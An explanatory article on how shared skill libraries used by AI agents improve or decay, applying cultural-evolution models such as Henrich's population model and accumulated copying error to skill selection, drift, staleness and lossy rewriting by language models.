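# Cumulative tool libraries in agent populations and how they drift

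## What a skill library is and how agents share one

A skill library is a store of reusable procedures, called skills, that one or more AI agents draw on while they work. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude). It can open files, run code, search the web and check the results, as well as answer questions. What an agent works out during one task is normally lost when the session ends. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new. A skill reduces this repeated work by saving the procedure as instructions, code or both, which an agent can load when it does that kind of task.

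Skills differ from the plans, memories and tools that agents also use. A plan serves one task and is then discarded. A memory records what happened, whereas a skill records how to act. A tool, such as a web search function, performs a single operation through a fixed interface. The difference between a tool and a skill depends more on history than on form. Li (2026) points out in *Dynamic Agent Skills* that the same Python function is a tool when an outside supplier maintains it and a skill when an agent proposes it, tests it and revises it from experience. A tool that an agent wrote for itself therefore counts as a skill.

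### The loop that produces a skill

Researchers divide a skill's lifecycle into different stages (Jiang and colleagues count seven, Li eight), but the core is a loop. An agent attempts a task, distils a skill from the record of the attempt, stores it, and later retrieves, runs and revises it.

Take an agent at a London firm whose user asks it to load a spreadsheet of invoices into the company database. The first attempt fails, because the database accepts dates only as year-month-day and the file contains entries such as 04/03/2026. The agent looks down the column, finds 27/03/2026, concludes that the day comes first, converts everything and loads the file. Then comes the distilling. The agent, or a second model that reads the log of the run, strips out what belonged to this one file, keeps what looks reusable and saves it:

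```
name: import-dated-spreadsheet
description: Loads a spreadsheet with a date column into the
  company database. Use when a user supplies a spreadsheet
  that contains dates.

1. Find the column that holds the dates.
2. Read each date as day/month/year.
3. Rewrite each date as year-month-day.
4. Load the rows into the database.
5. Check that the database gained as many rows as the file has.
```

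The skill is invented, but it has the same parts as a skill in Agent Skills, an open format that many agent products now share. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The description covers what the skill does and when to use it, so an agent can use it to decide when the skill applies. The body that follows can have any layout, and the folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

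Weeks later another user supplies another spreadsheet, and the agent has to find the skill. An agent that follows the format reads only names and descriptions when it starts, at roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. It reads the body once it decides that a skill fits the task, and opens scripts and reference files only when it needs them. This lets an agent have hundreds of skills available while reading the bodies of very few. It also makes the agent depend heavily on the description, and a good body can't make up for a bad description. Jiang and colleagues warn that a wrong or incomplete description can lead an agent to pick the wrong skill or miss the right one.

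The agent then runs the procedure, and the agent or a person may revise the file based on the outcome. But the outcome may not reveal an error. Suppose the new spreadsheet comes from the firm's New York office, where 04/03/2026 means April 3. Step 2 turns it into 4 March, but the row count in step 5 still matches, so the run looks like a success.

Some systems have an admission gate, a test that a new skill must pass before it is stored and agents can load it. Li considers this gate the most important boundary in the cycle, because agents can easily produce plausible candidates and the library improves only if something filters them. Admitted skills change what later agents do, and further skills are derived from those agents' work.

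### Code and written instructions

The date skill consists of written instructions. Its author could instead have put steps 2 and 3 into a short script that parses each entry as day, month and year. Jiang and colleagues compare the two forms. Code gives the same output for the same input, so ordinary software tests apply to it, but it breaks when an interface it relies on changes. Written instructions are easy to draft and easy for a person to check, but the model has to interpret them at every use, and conventional tests cannot verify them.

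Many skills mix text and code. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort skills by whether text, code or both accompany the main instructions, and note that skills with both are the hardest to keep consistent. If someone changes the date format in step 2 to month/day/year but forgets to update the script, the instructions and the script contradict each other, and the agent must decide which to follow.

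Li's survey also covers skills that exist only as changes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These skills work only with compatible models and aren't readable as text, whereas people and agents can open, edit and share skills written in words or code.

### Voyager and the first shared library

The design goes back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023), which introduced an agent that played the video game Minecraft. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the agent's situation and wrote a program to carry it out. The agent ran the program and sent error messages and game feedback back to GPT-4, and a second GPT-4 instance checked whether the task was complete. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task. If the program succeeded, the agent stored it, indexed by a numerical summary of its description. For each new task, the agent fetched the five closest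 matches, and new programs could call earlier ones. GPT-4 itself never changed, so the agent kept what it learned only in the library and in its log of completed and failed tasks.

Voyager found 63 distinct items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. The library's own contribution was narrower than that figure suggests. The agent made wooden and stone tools about equally fast with or without it, but only the version with the library made a diamond tool, and it did so in one run out of three. The library also helped when the agent started in a new world with an empty inventory. The full system crafted a diamond pickaxe in 19 rounds on average and succeeded every time, while the version without the library took 36 and failed in one run of three.

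Wang and colleagues also gave Voyager's finished skill library to AutoGPT, an agent of a different design. AutoGPT had failed all twelve attempts at four unfamiliar tasks without the library, but succeeded in four of twelve with it. The sample is tiny, but the result is an early case of one agent benefiting from skills that another had written.

### Three ways of sharing

In its new world, Voyager was a single agent reusing the library it had built in an earlier run. With a common library, many agents use the same stored skills. Block, a payments company, has an internal marketplace of hundreds of skills for jobs such as incident response and code review, and its engineers use them with several makes of agent. At BetterFutureLabs, when a review catches a recurring fault that the code-review skill missed, engineers update the skill and distribute the new version. Brainlabs, a marketing firm,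 has people review the skills that staff submit before sharing them. All three examples come from *Agent Skills* (Jones, 2026), an announcement from the industry body that now hosts the format.

An agent or its user can also copy a skill from another agent or a public registry and keep the copy separate. A correction or mistake in a common library reaches everyone who next loads the skill, but a correction to a separate copy reaches only those who fetch it, and each owner can edit their copy differently. If the New York office copies the date skill and changes step 2 to month/day/year, its version is a descendant of the London one. A lineage is the founding skill and everything copied, revised or derived from it. A population is the set of agents that can copy from one another or from a common library.

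Such populations can now be very large. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. On October 22, 2026, it gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms support the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and people have published 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. Jones adds that the million listings built up on a single registry, skills.sh, in seven months. Research has also grown quickly. Of the 124 papers that Li reviewed, 2 date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

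These totals measure the distribution channel and do not separate skills written by agents from those written by people. Jones describes skills mainly as packaged human expertise. However, Jiang and colleagues describe OpenClaw, a popular open agent framework designed to encourage agents to write their own extensions, so a user's library can contain both community downloads and skills written by the local agent.

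### Borrowing the vocabulary of cultural evolution

Researchers who study how human customs and technologies change already have words for most of what happens in a skill library. Kashima (2014), in *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, treats culture as information that passes from person to person by non-genetic means and can affect behaviour. A skill fits that definition fairly well if "agent" replaces "person", and it also outlasts the run that produced it. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation of language-model agents that leave lasting artifacts, relies on the same parallel with human culture. It treats persistent artifacts as necessary but not sufficient for long-term cumulative change.

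Innovation brings in something new, and Kashima distinguishes two kinds. In invention, the novelty arises inside the group, as when an agent writes the date skill after a failed load. In importation, it arrives from another culture, as when a firm installs someone else's date skill.

Transmission is the passing of a variant from one individual to another, which in a library means loading a skill or installing a copy. Human learners rarely reproduce a technique exactly. A copying error in a library is any unintended difference between what a skill does for the agent that acquires it and what it did for its source. Even an exact copy of a file can therefore produce a copying error, as happens when the London skill is copied unchanged to New York.

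Selection is any process that makes some skills more likely than others to be kept, used or copied. *Selm* (2026) describes a small example in a library for spreadsheet tasks. The library began with five skills and an accuracy of 17.5% on a set of tasks reserved for comparing versions. Adding five more skills in the first round left accuracy unchanged. In the second round the system added two and marked down four, and accuracy rose to 30%. It later retired three skills whose confidence scores had fallen to zero or below. The final library reached 36.43%, against 30.0% for the same model with no skills. Selection need not favor better skills, though. A skill with a broad, catchy description may win out over a better one because agents open it more often.

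Neutral drift is change in how common skills are that comes from chance in copying, not from differences in quality. Suppose five agents have one version of the date skill and five have another that works equally well. Ten new agents each copy one of the ten at random. The chance of another five-five split is 252 in 1,024, or about one in four, so one version usually becomes more common. If each new group copies the previous one in the same way, one version eventually disappears, unless an agent reinvents it.

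Chance can affect which variants survive even when some are better than others. Madsen (2012), in *Neutral Cultural Transmission in Time Averaged Archaeological Assemblages*, distinguishes neutrality from drift, which archaeologists often merge. Neutrality means that no force systematically favours one variant over another. Drift occurs because a population is finite and some individuals happen to be copied while others are not, and it continues even when selection favours one variant. A small group can lose a useful technology this way, and a small set of agents could likewise lose its better date skill.

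None of these processes alone amounts to progress. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, call culture cumulative only if a behaviour changes, others learn the new form, it improves performance, and the sequence repeats so that improvements build on one another. Young meerkats learn from adults to eat boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but no meerkat has improved on the practice. By that standard, a skill that has been installed a million times but never revised has spread without accumulating improvements.

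These processes are hard to tell apart from the outside. Anthropologists once found that random copying reproduced the popularity patterns of first names and dog breeds. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* reports that other statistics on the same traits were later found not to fit random copying, and that several processes can generate the same popularity curve. A registry's installation counts are similarly weak evidence of which process produced them.

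Experiments with a comparison group can better distinguish selection from other causes of change. In 2024 Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents play a donation game over ten generations, with the top half surviving each time and advising the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. Selection may have caused these changes, but the newcomers' strategies might have shifted the same way whichever agents had survived. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) therefore includes a neutral condition, in which the population changes without selection, to show the effect of selection by comparison.

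### What "drift" means

The literature on agents uses "drift" for at least two further things, neither of which is neutral drift.

*Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines library drift as the condition in which an agent's accumulated skills pull its expected success rate below what it achieves with no skills. In the paper's notation, this is E[pass@1 | S_t] < E[p₀], where pass@1 is the share of tasks solved on the first try, S_t is the set of active skills at round t, and p₀ is the pass rate without skills. The definition applies to the library as a whole. Zhang and colleagues stress that a library can drift even when every skill in it looks reasonable, for example because stale entries and near-duplicates crowd out the useful ones when the agent searches.

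*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean that a skill has gone stale. The skill was correct when its author wrote it, but since then a web address has moved, a software package has dropped a function, or a service has changed how users log in. If the firm's database starts to require a time as well as a date, the import skill fails even though nobody has edited it. Calling this "staleness" avoids confusion with other senses of "drift".

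Most changes in the outside world do not affect a given skill, so detecting staleness requires identifying which changes matter. For example, a version number may be essential in an installation command but can go out of date harmlessly in a passing comment. Fan and colleagues built a monitor that first identifies the assumptions a skill depends on and then checks only those. It raised no false alarms in 599 test cases where nothing relevant had changed, while checks that skipped the first step gave false alarms 40% of the time. Even with the best model they tried, the monitor caught only 76% of known changes.

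Neutral drift, library drift and staleness can each occur without the others, and they require different measurements. Counting which agents hold which version reveals neutral drift, which does not change the success rate when the versions are equally good. Detecting library drift requires a comparison with an agent that has no skills. Skills can become stale even when every copy is identical and the counts have not changed in months.

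## Models of when copied skills improve or decay

Whether copied skills improve or decay depends on how much learners lose in copying, how widely their results vary and how well they choose whom to copy. The best-known model of these effects comes from archaeology. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, tried to explain why Tasmanians had such a small toolkit when Europeans arrived. They had only about 24 kinds of tool and lacked the nets, fishhooks and boomerangs of their neighbours on the Australian mainland. They had also stopped making bone tools, which archaeologists find at older Tasmanian sites. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from the mainland 10,000 to 12,000 years before Europeans arrived, and Henrich argued that this isolation had left too few people to learn from.

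### Henrich's model

In Henrich's model, N people each have some level of skill, z, at a task such as making fishhooks. In the next generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The most common result lies α below the skill of the person copied, and β measures how widely the results scatter. The long upper tail raises the average 0.577β above the most common result, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the person copied.

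The change from one generation to the next follows in two steps:

1. The best of N people is, on average, β ln N above the population's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. Copying the best therefore gives learners a head start of β ln N.
2. Imperfect copying then costs them α − 0.577β on average.

Subtracting the loss from the head start gives the change in mean skill:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

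Skill improves when the result is positive and decays when it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the break-even population:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to copy. A population needs about 616 learners to keep a skill from declining at a ratio of 7, and about 4,550 at a ratio of 9. Each one-point increase in the ratio multiplies the required number by 2.72. Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* works through an easier skill, with a ratio of 2, for which five learners are enough. Simulations closely match these calculated thresholds. *Demography*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model in code, estimates thresholds of about 639 at a ratio of 7 and 4,806 at a ratio of 9.

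With β set to 1, the formula gives these changes in mean skill per generation:

| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −3.82 |
| 616 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 4,550 | +2.00 | 0 |
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |

In Henrich's model, if a population shrinks from 5,000 learners to 1,000, the easier of two skills keeps improving, but more slowly, while the harder one starts to decay. Henrich uses this to explain why Tasmanian stone tools got slightly better while other technologies disappeared.

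Progress in the model relies on rare successes. At an α/β ratio of 7, a learner surpasses the person copied about once in 1,100 attempts. Even at the break-even population of 616, nobody does so in 57% of generations. Skill holds steady only because the occasional gains are larger than the usual shortfalls. More variation therefore lowers the break-even population. If α is 9, raising β from 1 to 1.5 cuts it from 4,550 to about 227, because more scatter produces more exceptional results for the next generation to copy.

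Skill loss in Henrich's model differs from neutral drift, in which variants survive or disappear by chance. Henrich points out that drift isn't especially likely to remove the hardest skills, and that people could reinvent whatever they lost by chance. In his model, reinvention doesn't help a population below the threshold, because the skill decays again each time somebody rediscovers it.

### Why growth might stop

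Above the threshold, skill in Henrich's equation rises forever at a constant pace. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, argues that this can't last, because the more a culture has accumulated, the more each newcomer must learn before adding anything. He cites mathematics teaching in the UK, where even master's students learn nothing discovered after about 1900. Similarly, the age at which scientists and inventors were most likely to make a major contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000.

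Mesoudi builds this into the equation by multiplying α by the previous generation's mean skill. Copying losses then grow with skill until they cancel the gains, at a ceiling of

z_max = β(0.577 + ln N) / α

In his example, with N = 100, α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the ceiling is about 1.3. Halving α would double the ceiling. Doubling it by adding learners alone would require increasing their number from 100 to about 17,800, so making a skill easier to learn can be far more effective than recruiting learners.

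A second, more detailed simulation gives each learner a fixed 1,000 units of effort. Copying a trait takes 5 units, and each attempt at inventing one takes 10. Traits form a sequence, so nobody can learn the tenth without the first nine. Accumulation stops when learners use all their effort to learn existing traits. Adding learners raises the maximum number of traits, but only up to about 100 learners if each picks the best available trait at every step, or about 1,000 if each copies the entire repertoire of the most successful individual. If learners copy someone at random, population size makes no difference.

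Another drawback of copying a whole repertoire is that poor traits are copied along with good ones. A successful individual may have eight excellent techniques and two bad ones, and the next generation copies all ten. Mesoudi found, to his surprise, that this problem was worse when invention was easy, because one individual could add several traits in a lifetime and others then copied the good and the bad together.

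### Many skills at once

Henrich follows one skill, whereas a library holds many, and new skills often build on old ones. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, model a whole collection. They leave individuals out and track only the traits that a population has. Each run starts with two simple traits out of a possible ten and continues for 5,000 events of four kinds:

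- Invention adds one of the ten simple traits from scratch.
- Combination joins two existing traits into a new one.
- Modification makes a changed version of a trait, and the original can survive alongside it.
- Loss removes a trait.

Every trait has a usefulness score. A combined trait starts with its better parent's score and a modified trait starts with its source's score, then the simulation adds a small random amount that may be negative. Less useful traits are more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of the four events, ran each setting ten times, and merged the number, complexity and usefulness of the surviving traits into a single measure of cumulative culture.

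Considered alone, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in that measure. Combination explained 30% and modification about 10%, while invention had no significant effect. Culture accumulated only when losses made up at most half of all events, and it grew much richer when their share fell from 50% to 40%. The model does not represent copying itself. Lewis and Laland use the loss rate as a stand-in for copying fidelity because earlier work had shown that traits last longer when people copy them accurately.

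This result follows partly from the model's design. Each event adds or removes a trait, so the number of traits must fall if more than half of events are losses. Invention is also at a disadvantage because it can supply only ten simple traits and can never produce a complex one in a single step. Doubling the number of simple traits gave similar results, however. Loss also remained the most important factor when Lewis and Laland varied the four rates independently, although modification then overtook combination among the creative processes.

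Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, also start from the view that cumulative culture probably depends more on preserving knowledge than on refining it. In their model, accurate copying evolves when learning takes few resources, both from others and alone, and when traits are complex and problems difficult.

Low loss also has a drawback. When traits rarely disappeared and were modified often, Lewis and Laland's populations accumulated many versions of everything, including very poor ones, and never settled on a best approach. They attribute the poor traits to the lack of loss, since modification produces bad versions at any loss rate, but these accumulate only when loss is low.

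### The dispute over population size

Henrich's claim that population size matters has drawn sustained criticism. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object first to the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. In simulations where learners copy only their parents, or whatever is most common, population size has no effect on skill. If learners copy at random, population size affects skill only within a certain range. Vaesen and colleagues add that people in small-scale societies seem to learn mainly from their parents.

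Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They call the assumption conservative, since learners who always find the best performer are the least likely to lose a skill. They also point to a version of the equation in the 2004 paper, in which learners copy the best performer with probability p and their parents otherwise:

Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

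A smaller p slows the change but does not move the threshold. Population size stops mattering only when p is exactly zero. Field studies show that people learn first from their parents and then from more successful neighbours, which suggests that p is above zero.

This answers most of the objection, but the equation assumes that children lose nothing when they copy their parents. With p at zero, mean skill stays constant when it ought to fall. If children also lost some skill in copying their parents, a population would need more learners to maintain its mean skill.

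The two sides also disagree about what makes a skill complex. Henrich treats a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. Vaesen and colleagues note that complexity could instead mean having many interdependent parts. They cite *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014), which found a population effect under that definition only in some conditions. Henrich and colleagues respond that the effect reappears in the same model when learners copy the best performer. The shape of the distribution matters less. When Vaesen replaced the Gumbel curve with a normal one in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), the effect weakened slightly but remained.

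The historical evidence is weaker than the theory. According to Vaesen and colleagues, the bone points that Tasmanians gave up were easy to make by breaking long bones and grinding the ends. Tasmanians kept making harder things, including woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. Henrich and colleagues left this criticism for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on Tasmania.

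Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as environmental risk. Two found that larger populations had more complex technology, and six found no link. Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies counted only each group's inhabitants, while the theory concerns everyone who exchanges knowledge, including people in neighbouring groups. That is a fair reading, but it makes the theory hard to test where nobody has measured contact between groups. Results also differ by type of society. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found richer and more complex toolkits in larger populations across 40 farming and herding groups. Collard also co-wrote the critique with Vaesen. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that among hunter-gatherers,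 environmental risk predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does.

Laboratory experiments help explain the conflict. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 543 students made paper planes over eight generations. Some saw one plane from the previous generation, and others saw two or four. Groups of four produced more varied planes and better first-generation ones, so they had more to work with. Yet flight distance rose by 1.21 metres when students saw one plane and did not reliably change when they saw two or four. Students who saw more planes copied them less accurately, possibly because they had too much to remember.

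Earlier experiments had found that larger groups did better. Fay and colleagues note that participants in those experiments could see scores or rankings and study only the best example, whereas the students with paper planes had to look at every example. On this evidence, a larger population helps when learners can easily filter what it produces, and can hinder learning when they can't.

### What the variables mean for agents

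Nobody designed these models for AI agents, so each variable needs a counterpart in a skill library, and some fit badly.

Skill level, z, corresponds to how well a saved skill performs, for instance the share of tasks an agent completes with it. Henrich's z has no upper limit, but a success rate cannot exceed 100%. A skill that stops improving may have reached the maximum score on the test, so a fair comparison with the model would need harder tasks or a measure such as the range of cases a skill can handle.

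N is the number of independent attempts to improve a skill whose results somebody then compares, not the number of agents or installations. If a thousand agents load the same date skill and only ten of them revise it and submit their versions to a common test, N is ten. N may be lower still if those ten run on the same language model and tend to make the same changes, or if copying one another makes them less inventive. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) raises a related problem in human populations, where the effective population can be much smaller than the headcount when many people learn from one source.

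The number of versions each agent can examine also matters. Henrich and colleagues cite a reworking of the 2004 model in which the outcome depends on both the total population and the number of people each learner observes. An agent that tests five random versions from a Gumbel-distributed registry and keeps the best gains 1.6β on average over one that picks blindly, whether the registry holds a hundred versions or a million.

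The loss rate in Lewis and Laland's model corresponds to how often skills disappear from a library. People forget and die, but a stored file stays until someone deletes it, so a library without a policy for retiring skills has very low loss. In the simulation, very low loss led to the most accumulated culture, but it also preserved poor versions when modification was frequent. The finding that invention matters least is harder to apply to these libraries because Lewis and Laland rule out complex traits that appear in one step, whereas a language model can use what it learned in training to draft a twenty-step skill in one go.

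Mesoudi's learning cost takes a different form for agents. A person learns a technique once and has it for life, whereas an agent can copy a file with almost no effort but has to reread the instructions every time it uses them. Code reduces this reading, because an agent can call a program without reading the programs it depends on, while Mesoudi's learners have to work through the whole sequence. Finding the right skill takes more reading as the library grows. At roughly 100 tokens per name and description, scanning the million skills that people have published would take about 100 million tokens.

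α and β show the biggest difference between people and agents. Henrich's learners never make an exact copy, whereas computers do so routinely. It is tempting to set α to zero and conclude that shared skills must improve forever. But an exact copy has no scatter either, so β is also zero and the equation gives no change at all. A library in which agents only copy files stands still.

A skill can improve only if its copies vary, and the variation comes from revision. If revisions neither help nor harm on average, α equals 0.577β and the break-even population is a single agent. With ten agents and a reliable way to pick the best result, the skill gains 2.3β per round. Revisions may also help on average, for example when an agent can run the code, read the error message and fix the fault. Henrich allows for this in simple skills, where a learner's own experience can push the typical result above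 that of the person copied. He thinks this is rare in human crafts because people have already made the obvious improvements. It may be more common in a new skill library, at least until agents have found the easy fixes.

Files also let a population keep the original. In Henrich's model each generation replaces the last, so a master's skill is lost unless some learner matches it. An agent that writes a worse version of the date skill can go back to the old one. At a ratio of 7 with β set to 1, 100 human learners lose 1.82 points of skill per generation. If they could keep the best existing version whenever no new one beat it, their best version would never get worse and would improve by about 0.09 points per round on average. Smaller groups would improve more slowly, but there would be no minimum population needed to avoid decline.

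### How a library can decline anyway

A library that keeps exact copies, tests its revisions and holds on to the best version should therefore never get worse. When one does, at least one of the model's assumptions has failed. Henrich derives his model from a more general formula, the Price equation, which helps to locate the failure:

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) + E(f Δz)

Here f is how often agents copy a given version relative to the average. The first term, a covariance, is positive when agents copy better versions more often. The second term is the average change in performance from a version to its copies, weighted by how often each version is copied. If copies are exact and perform as their sources did, the second term is zero, and average performance can fall only if agents copy worse versions more often than better ones.

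Rewriting is the most obvious way for the second term to turn negative. Agents summarise skills, merge them and adapt them to new tasks, and each time the language model may leave out a condition or change a step. Experiments have measured such errors directly. If the library overwrites old versions, these errors bring back α and the population threshold. For example, if an agent shortens the date skill and drops the final check on the number of rows, every later version will lack the check unless somebody restores it or keeps the earlier file.

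Agents may also fail to identify the best skill. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes point out that a model in which learners copy the best performer guarantees that they find it, however small its lead. Real test scores are noisy, and two versions of a skill may differ by less than the noise. If copies are exact, choosing at random produces neutral drift, which is harmless on average. If rewriting is lossy, choosing at random removes the β ln N advantage of copying the best performer, so average performance falls no matter how many agents take part. Systematic mistakes are worse. When agents choose a catchy description over a better skill, the covariance is negative and performance falls even with perfect copies.

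As a registry grows, agents can find it harder to choose which skill to copy. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* (2022) argues that as similar options multiply and their payoffs become hard to see, learners may lose the ability to copy the successful ones. An agent choosing among fifty date-import skills with similar descriptions faces much the same problem.

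In Henrich's model, each person has a single skill level, and Lewis and Laland score each trait separately, so neither model allows a new trait to make another work less well. Skills in a library can interfere with each other because they compete for the agent's attention and can contradict one another, which can cause library drift. Parts within a skill can also interact. In the model by Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, the value of each part depends on several others. When nearly every part depends on nearly every other, performance before a small change is almost no guide to performance after it, so selection has difficulty accumulating improvements. Bad skills can also spread through the hitch-hiking Mesoudi describes, when an agent installs a successful agent's whole library. Comparing an agent's results with the full library and with one skill at a time would expose interference that tests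 of single skills miss.

Skills also go stale when the environment changes. This makes the second term of the Price equation negative even when no agent has changed the text. If staleness makes every version worse by the same amount, δ, per round, revisions must make up for a loss of α + δ instead of α.

More agents may not solve this problem. In the simulations of *Pathways to cultural adaptation* (2023), larger populations reached greater proficiency when the usefulness of traits stayed stable, but population size had no effect when usefulness changed often. Keeping the best version of a skill protects a library against bad rewrites, but it can do harm when conditions change, because the version that scored best last year may no longer work. Skills have to be retested under current conditions, or outdated ones will stay in use because of their old scores.

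## How errors enter a skill when files copy exactly

A computer can copy the date skill a million times without changing a character, so errors must enter a skill library in other ways. An agent may rewrite the skill or merge it with others. A different model may interpret the same text differently, or an agent may use the unchanged file on a database or task that its author never saw. Archaeologists developed a theory of how small copying errors build up in stone points and clay pots, but only part of it applies to software.

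### Small errors over many copies

Two lines that differ in length by less than 3% usually look identical. Eerkens and Lipo (2005) reasoned that a toolmaker who copies a stone point by eye will make errors too small to notice, and that the next toolmaker will copy those errors and add new ones. The errors are proportional to size, so they are larger on a long point than on a short one.

Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi (2012), in *An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation*, put the idea into mathematical form. If the original has size x₀, its size after t copies is

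x_t = x₀ × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × ε_t

Each ε is a random number that averages 1, with standard deviation σ. Across many independent chains of copies, the average size stays at x₀, but the chains spread apart:

standard deviation of x_t = x₀ √((1 + σ²)^t − 1)

If σ is 3%, the spread is about 9.5% of the original size after 10 copies, 31% after 100 and 66% after 400.

Hamilton and Buchanan (2009) concluded that the average should also shrink, because a chain that becomes small then makes small errors and tends to stay small. Kempe and colleagues disagree. In their model, most chains shrink, but a few grow large enough to keep the average from falling. After 400 copies, the median chain is about 16% smaller than the original, while the average has not changed. *Reconciling and Reassessing the Accumulated Copying Error Model's Population-Level Predictions* (Premo 2020) shows that the average depends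 on population size when the population is finite, because a small set of chains may contain none of the very large ones. Premo also found that errors build up less when a tool has to stay within certain sizes to work.

To test the model, Kempe and colleagues showed 200 people a picture of a handaxe on an iPad and asked them to resize a second picture to match it. The people were arranged in 20 chains of ten, and each person copied the previous person's result. The errors had a standard deviation of about 3.4%, and the sizes in different chains spread apart as the model predicts. But when the adjustable picture started larger than the target, people tended to leave it too large, and the average size rose along the chains.

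That rise is a consistent bias, so it grows in proportion to the number of copies. Random errors partly cancel, so their spread grows roughly with the square root of that number. Suppose each copy has a random error of 3% and a bias of 0.5%. After 36 copies, both have reached about 18%. Averaging 100 chains cuts the random part to 1.8% but leaves the bias at 18%. Similarly, an overseer who compares lineages of a skill can notice random errors because they make the lineages disagree, but a shared bias puts the same mistake in every lineage. Comparing the lineages with the original would still reveal it.

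### From sizes to software faults

Faults accumulate in a skill's lineage because a check that disappears stays missing until somebody puts it back. Errors in the size of a handaxe are easier to reverse, since the next person may make a smaller one. If each rewrite of a skill has a 1% chance of adding a fault, the chance of at least one fault after 50 rewrites is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Tests that catch nine faults in ten would reduce the risk per rewrite to 0.1% and the chance after 50 rewrites to about 5%.

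Faults enter the text through rewrites, so fifty exact copies add none. The calculation is optimistic in treating all faults as equally easy to catch. The date skill's only test is a row count, which never catches a swapped day and month. Faults of that kind would build up at the full rate however many others the test caught.

### Rewriting a skill

Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy up the date skill. Steps 2 and 3 look like one step, so the agent replaces them with "Convert each date to year-month-day." The new version is shorter and reads better, but the next agent can no longer learn from it that the day comes first in the original dates.

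In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on repeated rewriting, using models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Each chain started with a text written by a person. A model produced a new text from it and passed that to a fresh instance of the same model, for 50 generations. Depending on the chain, the instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They tracked length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language). After many generations, the texts often differed significantly from those produced by a single rewrite.

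They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the first. A slope near 1 means that differences between the starting texts survive, while a slope near 0 means that every chain ends near the same value, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. Attractors were stronger when the instructions were looser, and stronger for toxicity than for length. The experiment did not involve procedures, so it can't show whether a rewritten skill would still work. It found a consistent bias in rewriting, whereas Eerkens and Lipo's model has only random error.

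*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives repeated editing, using edits that have an exact inverse. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, and a fresh session would then merge the files back in date order. If both steps were done perfectly, the result would be the original ledger. Laban and colleagues ran ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 kinds of work. They scored the results with a separate program for each kind, so that changing the amount of butter in a recipe lost points but reordering the ingredients did not.

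Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, keeping 80.9% of the content. Claude 4.6 Opus kept 73.1% and GPT-5.4 kept 71.5%, while the 19 models averaged about half. Later models may well do better, since a version of GPT-4o from 16 months before GPT-5.4 kept only 14.7%.

Occasional large failures, meaning round trips that lost at least ten points, account for about 80% of the total loss. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had at least one such failure by the end of the first round trip and 38.1% by the end of the tenth. A constant risk of just under 5% per round trip would give about the same final figure, so the failures compound much as in the calculation above, but at a higher rate. A model can therefore get through a few trial rewrites without a large failure and still ruin many lineages over time.

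The date skill is much shorter than these documents, which should help. GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those ten times as long. However, weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but got it wrong. A reviewer will probably notice a missing step 2 sooner than a step 2 that has been changed to month/day/year.

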